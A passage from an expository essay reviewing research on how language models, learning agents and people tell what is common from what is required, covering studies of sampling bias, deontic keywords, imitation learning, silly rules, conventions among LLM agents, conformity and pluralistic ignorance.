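The pattern was also less regular in four versions of OLMo, an open model. In one version's answers, people report crimes in 75% of cases, but reporting is right in 58%. In two others, the model's own decisions fell between its answers about what is right and its answers about what people do. All four versions had been post-trained, so comparing them cannot show whether post-training separates the two kinds of answer.

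Nearly everyone also approves of reporting a serious crime, at least in principle. A model can learn from text that people call it right and, separately, that they often fail to do it. Distinguishing what is common from what is right is harder when a model only has information about how often people do something.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that training data records only facts about people, such as which of two answers a judge preferred, and that such facts cannot settle which answer the judge ought to have preferred. This is Hume's Law again, and it applies equally to children, who learn from smiles and scoldings. But the argument concerns whether a model's moral answers are justified. Even if none are, the model could still keep them separate from its answers about what is common.

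### How a typical answer can lean toward the ideal

Models separate the two less well when a question leaves room for both. Bear and Knobe had found that the amount people call normal usually lies between the average and the ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, which appeared in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, looked for something similar in language models. For each of a long list of quantities, they asked a model for the average, for the ideal, and for a *sample*, meaning simply a number of hours, drinks or lies. If A is the stated average, I the stated ideal and S the sample, the shift toward the ideal is:

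α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The last term is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample differs from the average in the direction of the ideal. For example, GPT-4 gave 3.36 hours as the average daily amount of television, 1.85 as the ideal and 3.25 as a sample. The sample is shifted 0.11 hours from the average toward the ideal, which is about 7% of the 1.51 hours between the two. Dividing by that distance makes the shift comparable with those for other quantities.

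The researchers first tried 36 quantities from earlier research on people, and GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them. But many of the samples make no sense. GPT-4 gave 3.7 as a number of calories to eat in a day, although it had put the average at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000. The formula counts this as a shift toward the ideal, even though it overshoots the ideal by almost 2,000 calories. GPT-4 also gave about three hours of sleep a night and three minutes of social media a day. In a repeat with the randomness in its answers set to zero, all 40 samples were between 2 and 4.

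A habit of naming small numbers would explain the result as well as a pull toward the ideal would. GPT-4's ideal was below its average for 30 of the 36 quantities, and was zero for 19 of them, so any small number was likely to fall on the same side of the average as the ideal. Given the same averages and ideals, a program that always answered "3" would have fallen on that side for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4. For the six quantities with an ideal above the average, such as exercise and sleep, GPT-4's sample was higher than the average only for cups of coffee and loads of laundry, which both had averages of about two.

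The wording of the prompt may explain this result. It was a bare phrase such as "number of calories for a person to consume in a day", which GPT-4 may not have treated as a question about real people. Even to a reader who takes it as a question, "to consume" sounds like a request for advice, and advice should lean toward the ideal.

A larger test used 500 quantities. After the researchers left out those for which the prompt failed or the average equaled the ideal, GPT-4's sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal for 304 of the remaining 444, compared with about 222 expected by chance. This total doesn't answer the objection, because it combines ideals above the average with ideals below it. If most of the ideals were again low, a tendency to give small numbers could produce the same majority. A separate count for the quantities with high ideals would settle this.

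The same problem affects the comparison with people. The sizes of GPT-4's shifts and people's shifts on the same quantities were almost uncorrelated (−0.02), and Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the model's ideals often differ from ours. But if a model answers "3" to every question, its shifts will not match people's even if its ideals do.

### An invented hobby

A better test used a made-up hobby, "glubbing", so that GPT-4's training data could not have covered it. The prompt listed how many hours 100 people spent glubbing, each with a grade from A+ to D−. The hours averaged about 45. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and more hours earned better grades. In another, doctors warned against too much of it and fewer hours earned better grades. In a neutral version, the best grades went to hours close to the average. GPT-4 then had to pick a sample number of hours or, in separate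 runs, state the average. The table gives the mean of 100 runs.

| Best grades went to | Average GPT-4 reported | Sample GPT-4 picked |
|---|---|---|
| Many hours | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Few hours | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Hours near the average | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The samples moved up when more glubbing was good and down when less was good. They did not move significantly when the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random. A habit of naming small numbers cannot explain the upward shift, which persisted with much larger numbers. When the hours averaged 445, GPT-4 picked 489 on average if more was better and 442 if less was better. The experiment therefore answers the objection for an invented hobby, but the objection still applies to the results for calories and sleep.

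GPT-4 may not have understood the request as the researchers meant it. Someone who has just read that doctors recommend glubbing might take "a sample number to represent glubbing hours" to mean a sensible amount. But GPT-4's picks still shifted in both directions when the researchers told it to make its number follow the distribution. Shapira and colleagues gave models a similar instruction in games, telling them to predict what a human would do, and the base models still beat the post-trained ones in 105 of 108 comparisons.

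Some models behaved differently from GPT-4. When fewer hours were better, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, picked numbers slightly *above* the average, a statistically significant difference. Llama 2 7B, a small model, did not reliably pick higher numbers when more hours were better. GPT-4 always reported the average correctly, and the grades affected its answer only when it had to choose a number itself.

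Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that the tendency begins in pretraining and that post-training strengthens it. In all five pairs of Llama models they tested on the 500 quantities, the post-trained model's samples were on the ideal side more often than the base model's. In the largest Llama 3 model, for example, the share rose from 73% to 78%. Their inference agrees with what Shapira and colleagues found in repeated games, but it relies on the test that small numbers could have distorted.

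The researchers worry about practical uses such as estimating when a patient will recover. When GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, 26 of its estimates differed from its own average in the direction of the ideal, usually because they were too short. Many were short by half a week or less, but a hospital that relied on them to plan could still run short of beds.

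In all these experiments, an idea of what is good affects an answer about what is usual. None of them shows a model inferring a duty from what is usual.

### "Must" and "ought to"

Words like "should" can also mislead a model that looks for obligations in text. "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is reasonable advice, but nobody has a duty to carry one. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models treat any sentence containing such a word as an obligation. They took 445 everyday sentences and 445 sentences about duties, and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to each. They then asked models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it was about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

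GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the everyday sentences without a word like "must" or "have to" and for 98% of those with one. Averaged across the models, "must" had the largest effect on these sentences and "have to" the smallest. People also rated some of the sentences from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation).

| | People, without the word | People, with it | GPT-4o, without the word | GPT-4o, with it |
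|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| Sentences about duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |

In everyday sentences, adding a word like "must" raised people's average rating by 1.4 points and GPT-4o's by 4.8. With the added word, people's average was also above the middle of the scale, so they too saw an obligation, but a weaker one than GPT-4o's ratings indicated.

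GPT-4o's low ratings for duties are at least as worrying. One item describes a father of two who updates their emergency contact information at school. Most parents would call this a duty, but GPT-4o rated such sentences as expressing almost no obligation when they lacked a word like "must". A model that relied on these words would miss many norms that people express in other ways. It would probably miss even more in text by other models, which Hart and colleagues found use "should" and "have to" less than people do.

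Whether GPT-4o was wrong about the everyday sentences is debatable. "You must take an umbrella" has the form of a requirement even if nobody is bound by it, so a linguist might well call it deontic. Someone can recognize that a sentence states an obligation without accepting that the obligation exists, as an atheist does when reporting the rule about hats in church. Park and colleagues also asked a stricter question, whether the sentence demands compliance in all cases. GPT-4o and two other models answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the added word. Several others still answered yes more often when the word was included.

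The researchers wrote 110 short stories about someone who was unable to fulfill an obligation, and asked models whether the person still had to comply. Adding "must" or a similar word also had little effect on these answers, and the differences were inconsistent.

Park and colleagues reduced the bias by putting a few labeled examples in the prompt, including everyday sentences that contained such a word but imposed no obligation. Without examples, six models on average classified 88% of everyday sentences with an added word as obligations. This fell to 48% with one positive and one negative example, 41% with two of each, and 28% when the researchers also asked for reasoning. The models still recognized about 95% of the sentences about duties. For GPT-4o, a single pair of examples cut the rate from 62% to 8%. It could probably already distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and the examples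 mainly clarified the question. The smaller Qwen 7B still classified 47% of everyday sentences as obligations, even with all four examples and the request for reasoning.

### From "must" to "may"

Once a model has identified an obligation, it needs to work out what follows from it. If people must do something, they are allowed to do it, but the reverse does not hold, since people may wear hats without having to. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 640 problems about such one-step inferences. The models got between 70% and 84% right with no help. GPT-4o did best, and reached 97% when the prompt included one solved example of each kind of inference.

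Most of the models often rejected the inference that if something is obligatory, it is permitted. Yet they usually accepted the logically equivalent inference that if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory. For example, they agreed that if it is unacceptable to lie in court, nobody has to lie there.

Some of these failures are due to flaws in the test. In one problem, GPT-4o had to judge whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". It answered no, because having a choice suggests that one may also decline. The benchmark counted this as an error, but GPT-4o's reading is more natural.

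The models made a less excusable mistake with "or". They tended to accept that if you must tell the truth, then you must tell the truth or lie. Standard deontic logic allows this step, because any statement implies that either it or some alternative is true. But most people find the conclusion absurd, because it sounds as if lying would also fulfill the duty. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox. Ozeki and colleagues therefore counted the inference as wrong.

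GPT-4o was also weaker on inferences about the scope of a rule. Suppose that all first-year students must submit assignments, and Mia is not a first-year student. It does not follow that Mia has no assignments to submit, because second-year students may have to submit them as well.

A model's prior assumptions about right and wrong can also interfere with its reasoning. GPT-4o solved 94% of the one-step problems when the statements agreed with common sense, 87% when they contained made-up words, and 72% when they contradicted common sense, such as the premise that parents have no obligation to care for their children. Psychologists have found the same weakness in people. All the models in this study and in Park and colleagues' date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

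The models' most common errors did not include inferring a requirement from a permission, as in "You may help others, so you must". This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that they do not generally treat what is acceptable as compulsory. But the problems gave no information about how many people help others, so they did not test whether the models mistake what is common for what is required.

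### The missing experiment

Literature searches found no experiment that gives a model only the frequency of a behavior, or only a sentence such as "Hibbles listen to this kind of music", and then asks what members of the group should do. Sivaprasad and colleagues came close when they showed GPT-4 the glubbing hours without grades, but they asked it to pick a number, not to say how long people should glub. Experiments on whether AI agents copy each other do not answer the question either, because an agent may copy others without judging that it should.

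Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers would need to invent a new group, such as the Dorvans, because models have probably read about Hibbles and Glerks. They could tell the model in some runs that 90% of Dorvans eat their soup cold, and in others that 10% do. They could also compare a statement about the group ("Dorvans eat their soup cold") with one about an individual ("This Dorvan eats soup cold"), as Roberts and colleagues did with children. They should ask each question in a separate conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.

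| Question | What it would test | Reasonable answer if 90% eat it cold |
|---|---|---|
| How will the next Dorvan eat soup? | Whether the model used the frequency | Probably cold |
| Do Dorvans have a rule about this? | Norm detection | Perhaps |
| Is it all right for a Dorvan to eat soup cold? | Whether common behavior seems acceptable | Yes |
| Is it wrong for a Dorvan to eat soup hot? | Whether common behavior seems compulsory | Nothing suggests so |

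A model that labeled eating hot soup as wrong would be making the children's mistake. If it only became more confident that eating cold soup was acceptable, its reasoning would be similar to that of adults.

The researchers would have to allow for what the model already thinks of cold soup. Suppose it rates from 0 to 100 how much a Dorvan should eat soup in a given way. Let y be its usual rating for any statement of this kind, b its preference for hot soup, and f the effect of frequency. Its ratings would then be:

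- cold soup, when most eat it cold: y − b + f
- cold soup, when few do: y − b − f
- hot soup, when most eat it hot: y + b + f
- hot soup, when few do: y + b − f

The average rating for the common way minus the average for the rare way is 2f, because y and b cancel out. If y is 58 and both b and f are 8, a model told that most Dorvans eat their soup cold will rate cold and hot soup equally, at 58. Researchers who tested only that version would conclude that frequency had no effect. Across both versions, the common way averages 66 and the rare way 50, a difference of 16 points.

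The questions also need careful wording. "Should" can express a prediction, as in "the train should be here by now", and the word may affect models' answers. Some questions should avoid it, for instance by asking whether a Dorvan who eats soup hot has anything to apologize for. Others should be reversed, so that a model's tendency to say yes isn't mistaken for following the majority. The model should also be allowed to answer that it cannot tell. A high percentage might raise any rating, so some runs should state that 90% of Dorvans have gray eyes and leave out how they eat their soup.

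Two further versions would test how the model explains the habit. In one, the Dorvans' stoves have all broken, so they cannot heat soup. A model that weighs the evidence should become less confident that there is a rule, even though the frequency is still 90%. In the other, Dorvans scold anyone who heats soup. If the model does not become more confident that there is a rule, the questions are not sensitive enough to detect changes in its confidence.

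Researchers should also test base models, to show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible for any effect. Base models do not answer questions reliably, but researchers can compare the probabilities they give to continuations such as "wrong" and "fine", much as Shapira and colleagues did with "accept" and "reject". Post-trained models might say that every Dorvan is free to choose simply because their training rewarded tolerant answers about other people's customs. To test them indirectly, researchers could ask a model to score job applications from Dorvans that are identical except that one applicant mentions liking hot soup, and see whether that applicant scores lower.

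## What happens when artificial agents act on the norms they infer?

A chatbot that wrongly infers that Dorvans must eat their soup cold will give a bad answer, but a robot cook that makes the same mistake would refuse to heat the soup, giving anyone who watched it one more reason to think there was a rule. Most research on agents that act on what they see others do comes from games and simulations, and the oldest problem in this research is not specific to norms.

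### Braking because the brake light is on

The simplest way to make a machine behave like people is to have it copy them. In *behavioral cloning*, engineers record what an expert, such as a driver, sees and does, and train a program to predict each action from what the expert saw at that moment. The program then does whatever it predicts the expert would do.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, in a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the program makes ten decisions a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only twice in 600 decisions, once when the driver starts braking and once when she stops. It predicts the recordings with 99.7% accuracy, but a car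 that followed it would never start to brake. The rule treats an effect of braking as its cause. More recordings of the same driver would not expose the mistake, because the light and the braking go together in those too.

De Haan and colleagues produced this problem by giving programs information that should have made their tasks easier. In several Atari games, for example, they displayed the expert's previous move as a number on the screen. In Pong, programs given the number predicted the expert's moves better than programs without it, but scored worse when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving simulation by Wang's team, in which a program given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions. Wang's team did not test for causal confusion, so this is weaker evidence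 than the games.

The remedy is to separate the action from whatever usually accompanies it. If someone switched the brake light on and off by hand, the expert would ignore it, and the program could learn to do the same. Similarly, when an office tap breaks, a newcomer can see whether people still wash up when it is inconvenient. De Haan and colleagues train a program that can ignore any combination of its inputs, which gives them many versions to compare. They then either ask the expert what to do where the versions disagree, or try the versions out and favor those that score well.

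Later methods need less help from the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings to correct programs that just repeat the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary a system's starting state to find out which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrate the method on two simple control tasks.

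Causal confusion resembles overimitation, in which children copy steps that do nothing, but the errors differ. A child who taps a jar because she thinks it loosens the lid is wrong about the tap's effect, while the driving program misidentifies what causes the driver to brake. The child also still gets the jar open. Many children who copy a useless step aren't confused about what it does. They think it is a rule and may object when a puppet leaves it out, but nothing in behavioral cloning would lead a program to object to how others drive.

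A program trained by behavioral cloning would overimitate for a different reason. If engineers trained it on a grandmother who taps jars, it would tap them too, because its training objective is only to match her actions, and useless steps count as much as useful ones.

### Arrows that nobody shoots

A smarter program might work out what the grandmother wants and leave out the tapping, but that can be a mistake too. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. They use only dark feathers, and they smoke every part of the arrow, including the feathers, which seems to serve no practical purpose. An AI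 system that learned to make arrows by inferring their purpose might skip such steps. But one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers is mocked, so at least some of these habits are norms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *silly* if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and *important* if it does. They stress that silly rules may mean a great deal to the people who follow them. They propose that silly rules help a group by showing its members whether people enforce rules.

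Their model has groups of 100 agents who meet in pairs. In each meeting, one agent is the possible victim of an outsider who may break a rule, and the other is a bystander. Some agents always punish violations and others never do. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys it and loses 1 if not. Whether the outsider obeys a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's score. Punishers lose a small part of their score at every meeting to show that they will punish. Every agent knows the rules, but none knows how many punishers there are, and any agent may leave the group permanently at any time. Leaving is worth 0 points, so it makes sense to stay only if more than half the agents are punishers.

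In some simulations, agents began as confident as if they had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. In others, they began with the equivalent of 1.2 and 0.8, which also gives an estimate of 60% punishers but leaves them as unsure as newcomers. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the confident agent's estimate to 30/51, or 59%, and the unsure agent's to 1.2/3, or 40%. The unsure agent might therefore leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules give it more evidence about how many others punish. If silly rules govern nine meetings in ten, the agent observes about ten bystanders for every meeting in which it could lose a point.

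When signaling reduced agents' rewards only slightly and agents were unsure, about 75% of groups with this many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized, if they survived at all. In another set of simulations, only 40% of agents were punishers, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner in those simulations, which the researchers count as an advantage.

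The benefit of silly rules disappeared when agents were already confident, because they learned little from the rules and still lost points by signaling. When each signal took away 0.02 points, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. If 60% of agents are punishers, an agent gains an average of 0.2 points when she is the victim in an important meeting. She is the victim half the time, so she gains an average of 0.1 points per important meeting. A punisher who has to signal at ten meetings for every important one loses 0.2 points, twice what she gains.

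The model also assumes that people who punish violations of silly rules will punish violations of important ones. In an office where people enforce the dress code but ignore bullying, a newcomer who saw someone frown at a colleague's tie would be wrongly confident that bullying would be punished too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that cannot tell silly rules from important ones will expect dress codes to be as similar from place to place as rules against speeding. When it cannot follow every rule, it will also cut back on all of them equally, even though it should sacrifice the silly ones first. Doing so needs care, since an Awá villager might rather have fewer arrows than arrows that break a rule against bright feathers. The researchers also ask what would happen if many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, ignored silly rules. People might then have less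 evidence about whether anyone enforces the important ones.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

Agents in that model know every rule from the start and never have to learn how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied agents that had to learn everything by trial and error. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, moved around a simulated field and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One color of berry was poisonous. The poison took effect after 100 time steps and reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was unlikely to work out which one had poisoned it.

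Agents could also zap each other. This normally cost the attacker 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no rules, zapping never paid.
- With one taboo, an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed color in the eyes of the others, and whoever zapped it gained 15 points.
- With two taboos, the same happened to an agent that ate a certain harmless berry.

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with one taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. They learned even faster with two taboos, because they broke the rules more often early on and so had more practice at spotting and zapping offenders. Once punishment was quick and reliable, they learned to avoid both berries. When tested alone in an empty room with one object, agents trained with two taboos were also more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry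 and quicker to zap an offender.

The second taboo had drawbacks, since each justified punishment lost the group 20 points overall and agents passed up good food. Groups with two taboos still earned more in total than groups with one during the middle of training. With training divided into ten periods, the difference was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The extra taboo helped while agents were still learning to enforce rules but gave no significant advantage later.

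Köster and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show why human societies have such rules. They chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so they assumed the motive to enforce rules and studied only how well agents learned to do it. A second taboo on a harmful berry would presumably have provided the same practice without wasting food. The agents also could not know that one taboo was important and the other silly, since they were punished for eating either berry.

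### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Language-model agents already know many norms when they join a group, so researchers who want to see what these agents learn from each other also use arbitrary rules. For example, Wynn and colleagues created 48 silly norms, some based on instructions such as writing more than 400 words, so that an agent could learn that they were norms only from the group.

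In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether such agents would develop a convention of their own. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. In each round, both agents chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent remembered only its last five rounds, and its prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on a single letter by about the 15th round. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

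Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test with only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M first 50.8% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. By the third round they chose M 56% of the time, because agents reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history chose Q only 45% of the time. Since agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched, such small differences grew until one letter took over, an effect that testing a single agent's first choice would have missed.

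The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. Experiments with people have suggested that it takes about 25% of the group. In this study, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

These agreements are conventions in Bicchieri's sense, since self-interest is enough to sustain them. The experiment provides no evidence that agents regarded the letter as binding. Researchers could test this by no longer awarding points and checking whether agents keep using the letter and whether they object when a newcomer uses a different one.

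### Six wrong answers

Copying others is sensible when the only aim is to match them, but risky when the right answer does not depend on what they think. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments to language models in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. A model answered 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reasoning, first alone and then after six other agents had all given the same answer. The table shows how often models got a question right alone and then wrong after the other agents had answered.

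| Model | Group is wrong | Group is wrong after earlier right answers | Group is right after earlier wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 15% | 43% |
| Qwen2 72B | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15% | 44% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40% | 28% | 66% |

The last column looks more like a measure of distrust, although Weng and colleagues describe all three as rates of conformity. Models often rejected a correct answer from agents that had been wrong before, whereas a model that simply went along with the group would have been right. The models seem to have treated the other agents' answers as evidence and given too much weight to their past mistakes. Some of the changes may also be noise, since a model can answer a hard question differently on a second attempt.

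Changing one's mind because others disagree can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model and six others are each right 70% of the time. If all seven work independently and the six agree against the model, the odds are (0.7/0.3)⁵ to 1, or about 69 to 1, that the model is wrong. If the six are copies of one another that always make the same mistakes, they count as one opinion and the odds are even. Agents built on the same model are likely to be closer to copies than to independent judges.

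People may follow others because the others might be right, which psychologists call informational influence, or to meet the others' expectations, which they call normative influence. To separate the two, researchers could tell a model that the other agents picked their answers by rolling dice. A model that uses the others' answers as evidence should then ignore them. If it still went along, it would be treating their agreement as a reason in itself. Weng and colleagues did not run this test. They did ask two models to explain why they had conformed, but a model's later account of its answer is poor evidence of what caused it. Llama 3 70B's explanations cited the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

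When asked to double-check its answers, Llama 3 70B went along with a previously reliable group's wrong answers 23% of the time, down from 44%, but Qwen2 72B did so 45% of the time, up from 31%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models were generally more independent than smaller ones, which gives some reason to expect current models to be more independent.

In the *NormGym* experiments of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could tell shared habits from the enforced rule, so it did not treat conduct as binding merely because it was common. But breaking the rule meant failing the task, which gave the model a practical reason to track the rule.

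An agent can also obey a norm only because its designers made it do so. The program in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation obeyed any norm it was confident existed, even though nobody there punished anyone. The researchers say they studied how agents learn what a norm requires and left open what would motivate agents to follow it. They suggest that agents without a built-in dislike of violations might learn to expect punishment and comply for that reason.

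### "What does a person such as I do?"

In the game with letters, the researchers asked each model to predict a player's next choice and treated the prediction as its move. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues believe that people decide in much the same way. They set out this theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and developed it in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. In their model, a person has something like a language model in her brain. She predicts what someone like her would do, and does it. She need not ask herself anything in words, but her decision works as if she had answered a series of questions:

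1. What is going on here?
2. Who am I in this setting?
3. How do people like me usually act in it?

Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. She will most likely eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she also becomes less likely to eat one in many other situations. The model does not assign values to the fruit or assume that Alice maximizes anything. Weighing consequences is just another pattern that people learn. Economists, for example, learn to use it where their colleagues expect it.

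The theory explains in two steps how a convention acquires normative force. A *convention* is behavior that people reproduce because of precedent, and at first they don't treat it as required. For example, if we could replace some of an office worker's memories of colleagues washing their cups with memories of colleagues leaving them unwashed, she would become less likely to wash hers, and the effect would grow with the number of memories we replaced.

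The second step is disapproval. When somebody frowns at a dirty cup, colleagues who see it become less likely to leave a cup themselves and more likely to frown at the next one. Once frowning at dirty cups has itself become a convention, washing up is a norm. Leibo and colleagues add that the convention must hold among people who are mostly strangers, which would exclude a rule specific to one small office. Disapproval affects bystanders as well as the offender, just as complaining to a friend about the prime minister's conduct can change what the friend expects of prime ministers.

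This account easily explains why rules can be arbitrary, since a group can come to disapprove of bright feathers as easily as of theft. It explains less about children because it starts with adults who have already absorbed a culture. It does not explain, for example, why a three-year-old would object when someone pushes a snail shell the wrong way.

### An office where everyone takes bribes

If a norm is whatever people conventionally enforce, it is hard to see how a common and approved practice could be wrong. In a country where officials everywhere take bribes and mock anyone who refuses, taking bribes would be normative by the theory's definition. An official there who did what people like her do would take the money. If she said instead that bribery is wrong, whatever everyone does and thinks, the theory could predict that she might say this, but nothing in it would make her right.

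Leibo and colleagues point out that everyone belongs to several groups at once and that reformers often appeal to people's identities, so they do not regard people as mere conformists. The official may also be a churchgoer, and churchgoers like her refuse bribes. This explains how dissent can arise, but it makes her claim a conflict between the norms of the office and those of the church, and gives no reason to prefer either.

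She might argue that bribery harms people who cannot afford to pay. Under the theory, norms can be harmful or unfair, but what counts as a good argument depends on the standards a community enforces. If the harm is irrelevant by her colleagues' standards, the theory provides no other standard by which they are mistaken.

A defender could reply that the theory is meant only to describe how people behave, not to establish what is right. A psychologist can explain how children learn arithmetic without proving that 7 + 5 = 12, and can likewise explain how people learn to condemn bribery without settling whether they should. The objection therefore does not refute the theory as psychology, but it does show that "appropriate", in the theory's sense, cannot replace "right".

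The difference matters more to someone building an agent this way. An agent that did whatever a person in its position does would take bribes in that office. Its designers could have it imitate honest officials instead, but they would have to decide for themselves which officials it should imitate.

The choice of training text raises the same problem. Leibo and colleagues note that a language model trained only on material from 1950 would absorb very different norms about gender and authority from one trained on material from 2025. They also think that norms absorbed this way, by people or models, change through repetition and hardly at all through argument. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a similar risk in using children's stories to teach robots behavior. Stories only ten or twenty years old may contain ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion,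 and a robot that acted on those ideas could help them persist.

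## When does the step from common to required mislead, and what corrects it?

A robot that learned about parenting from old stories would pick up outdated norms, but a newcomer who treats her colleagues' habits as rules often does well. People seldom keep up a tiresome practice without a reason. If they could easily do something else, and those who do get disapproving looks, there is probably a rule. Even when the evidence is much weaker, it can be sensible to act as if there were one.

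### When it pays to imagine rules

Suppose the newcomer notices 20 things that everybody in the office seems to do, such as washing cups and leaving the window seat free. She thinks each has a 20% chance of being a rule, so she expects about four of them to be rules. Following a practice takes her two minutes, and she would give up 30 minutes to avoid the embarrassment of breaking a rule.

- If she follows all 20 practices, she loses 20 × 2 = 40 minutes.
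- If she follows none, she can expect to lose 4 × 30 = 120 minutes.

She does better to follow all 20 "rules", even though about 16 of them are imaginary. Following a supposed rule makes sense whenever the chance that it is real is above 2/30, or about 7%.

This argument justifies washing her cup as a precaution, even if she thinks there is probably no rule about it, but it doesn't justify correcting other people. Suppose that reminding a colleague of a real rule is worth 5 minutes to her, and that reminding someone of an imaginary one does as much harm as losing 20 minutes. She should then speak up only if she is more than 80% sure that the rule exists. A three-year-old who corrects a puppet risks much less, because a puppet can't take offense and an adult may tell her if she is wrong. Objecting could be a low-risk way for children to find out whether there is a rule, though this is only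 a guess about why they do it.

Caution also keeps people from discovering which rules are imaginary, because someone who follows every apparent rule never sees what happens when she breaks one. The language models in *NormGym* likewise improved their beliefs most after breaking the rule themselves. Meanwhile, colleagues who see the newcomer washing up may take it as further evidence of a rule, and if everyone reasons this way, an office can keep a rule that nobody wants.

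### Rules that few people support

Inferring what is required from what is common can mislead people when they misjudge what the rest of their group privately thinks, which is called pluralistic ignorance. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes an early case from a survey of American college students. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they voted to keep them out because they thought the other members objected.

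People who hide their own views can still take everyone else's behavior at face value, partly because they feel their own embarrassment but not other people's. A confused student who is afraid to ask a question sees that nobody else has raised a hand and concludes that the others understand the lecture. People also overestimate how much their feelings show, so the student may think she looks more puzzled than the others when they all look equally calm.

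Student drinking is a well-known example. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with each other. Over time, men's attitudes moved toward what they wrongly believed the average student thought, so this kind of mistaken belief can become partly true.

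Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether telling students that they overestimate each other's comfort with drinking would change how much they drank. In their first week of classes, 452 new Princeton students attended one of two kinds of group discussion. One kind explained this mistake and asked why students make it. The other was about making responsible decisions. Before the discussions, the students who later completed the study rated their own comfort with drinking at 6.98 on average, on a scale from 1 to 11, and the average student's at 7.76.

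Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misperception reported 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others. The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 143 of the 452 students took part in the follow-up, they reported their own drinking, and the result was borderline statistically significant. Every student attended some discussion, so the study also cannot show how much either kind changed drinking compared with no discussion.

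Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the discussion weakened the norm by showing students that not everyone supported it. The discussion doesn't seem to have worked by correcting students' estimates, because by the follow-up the gap between their own comfort and the comfort they attributed to the average student had shrunk about equally in both groups.

### What Saudi husbands thought their neighbors thought

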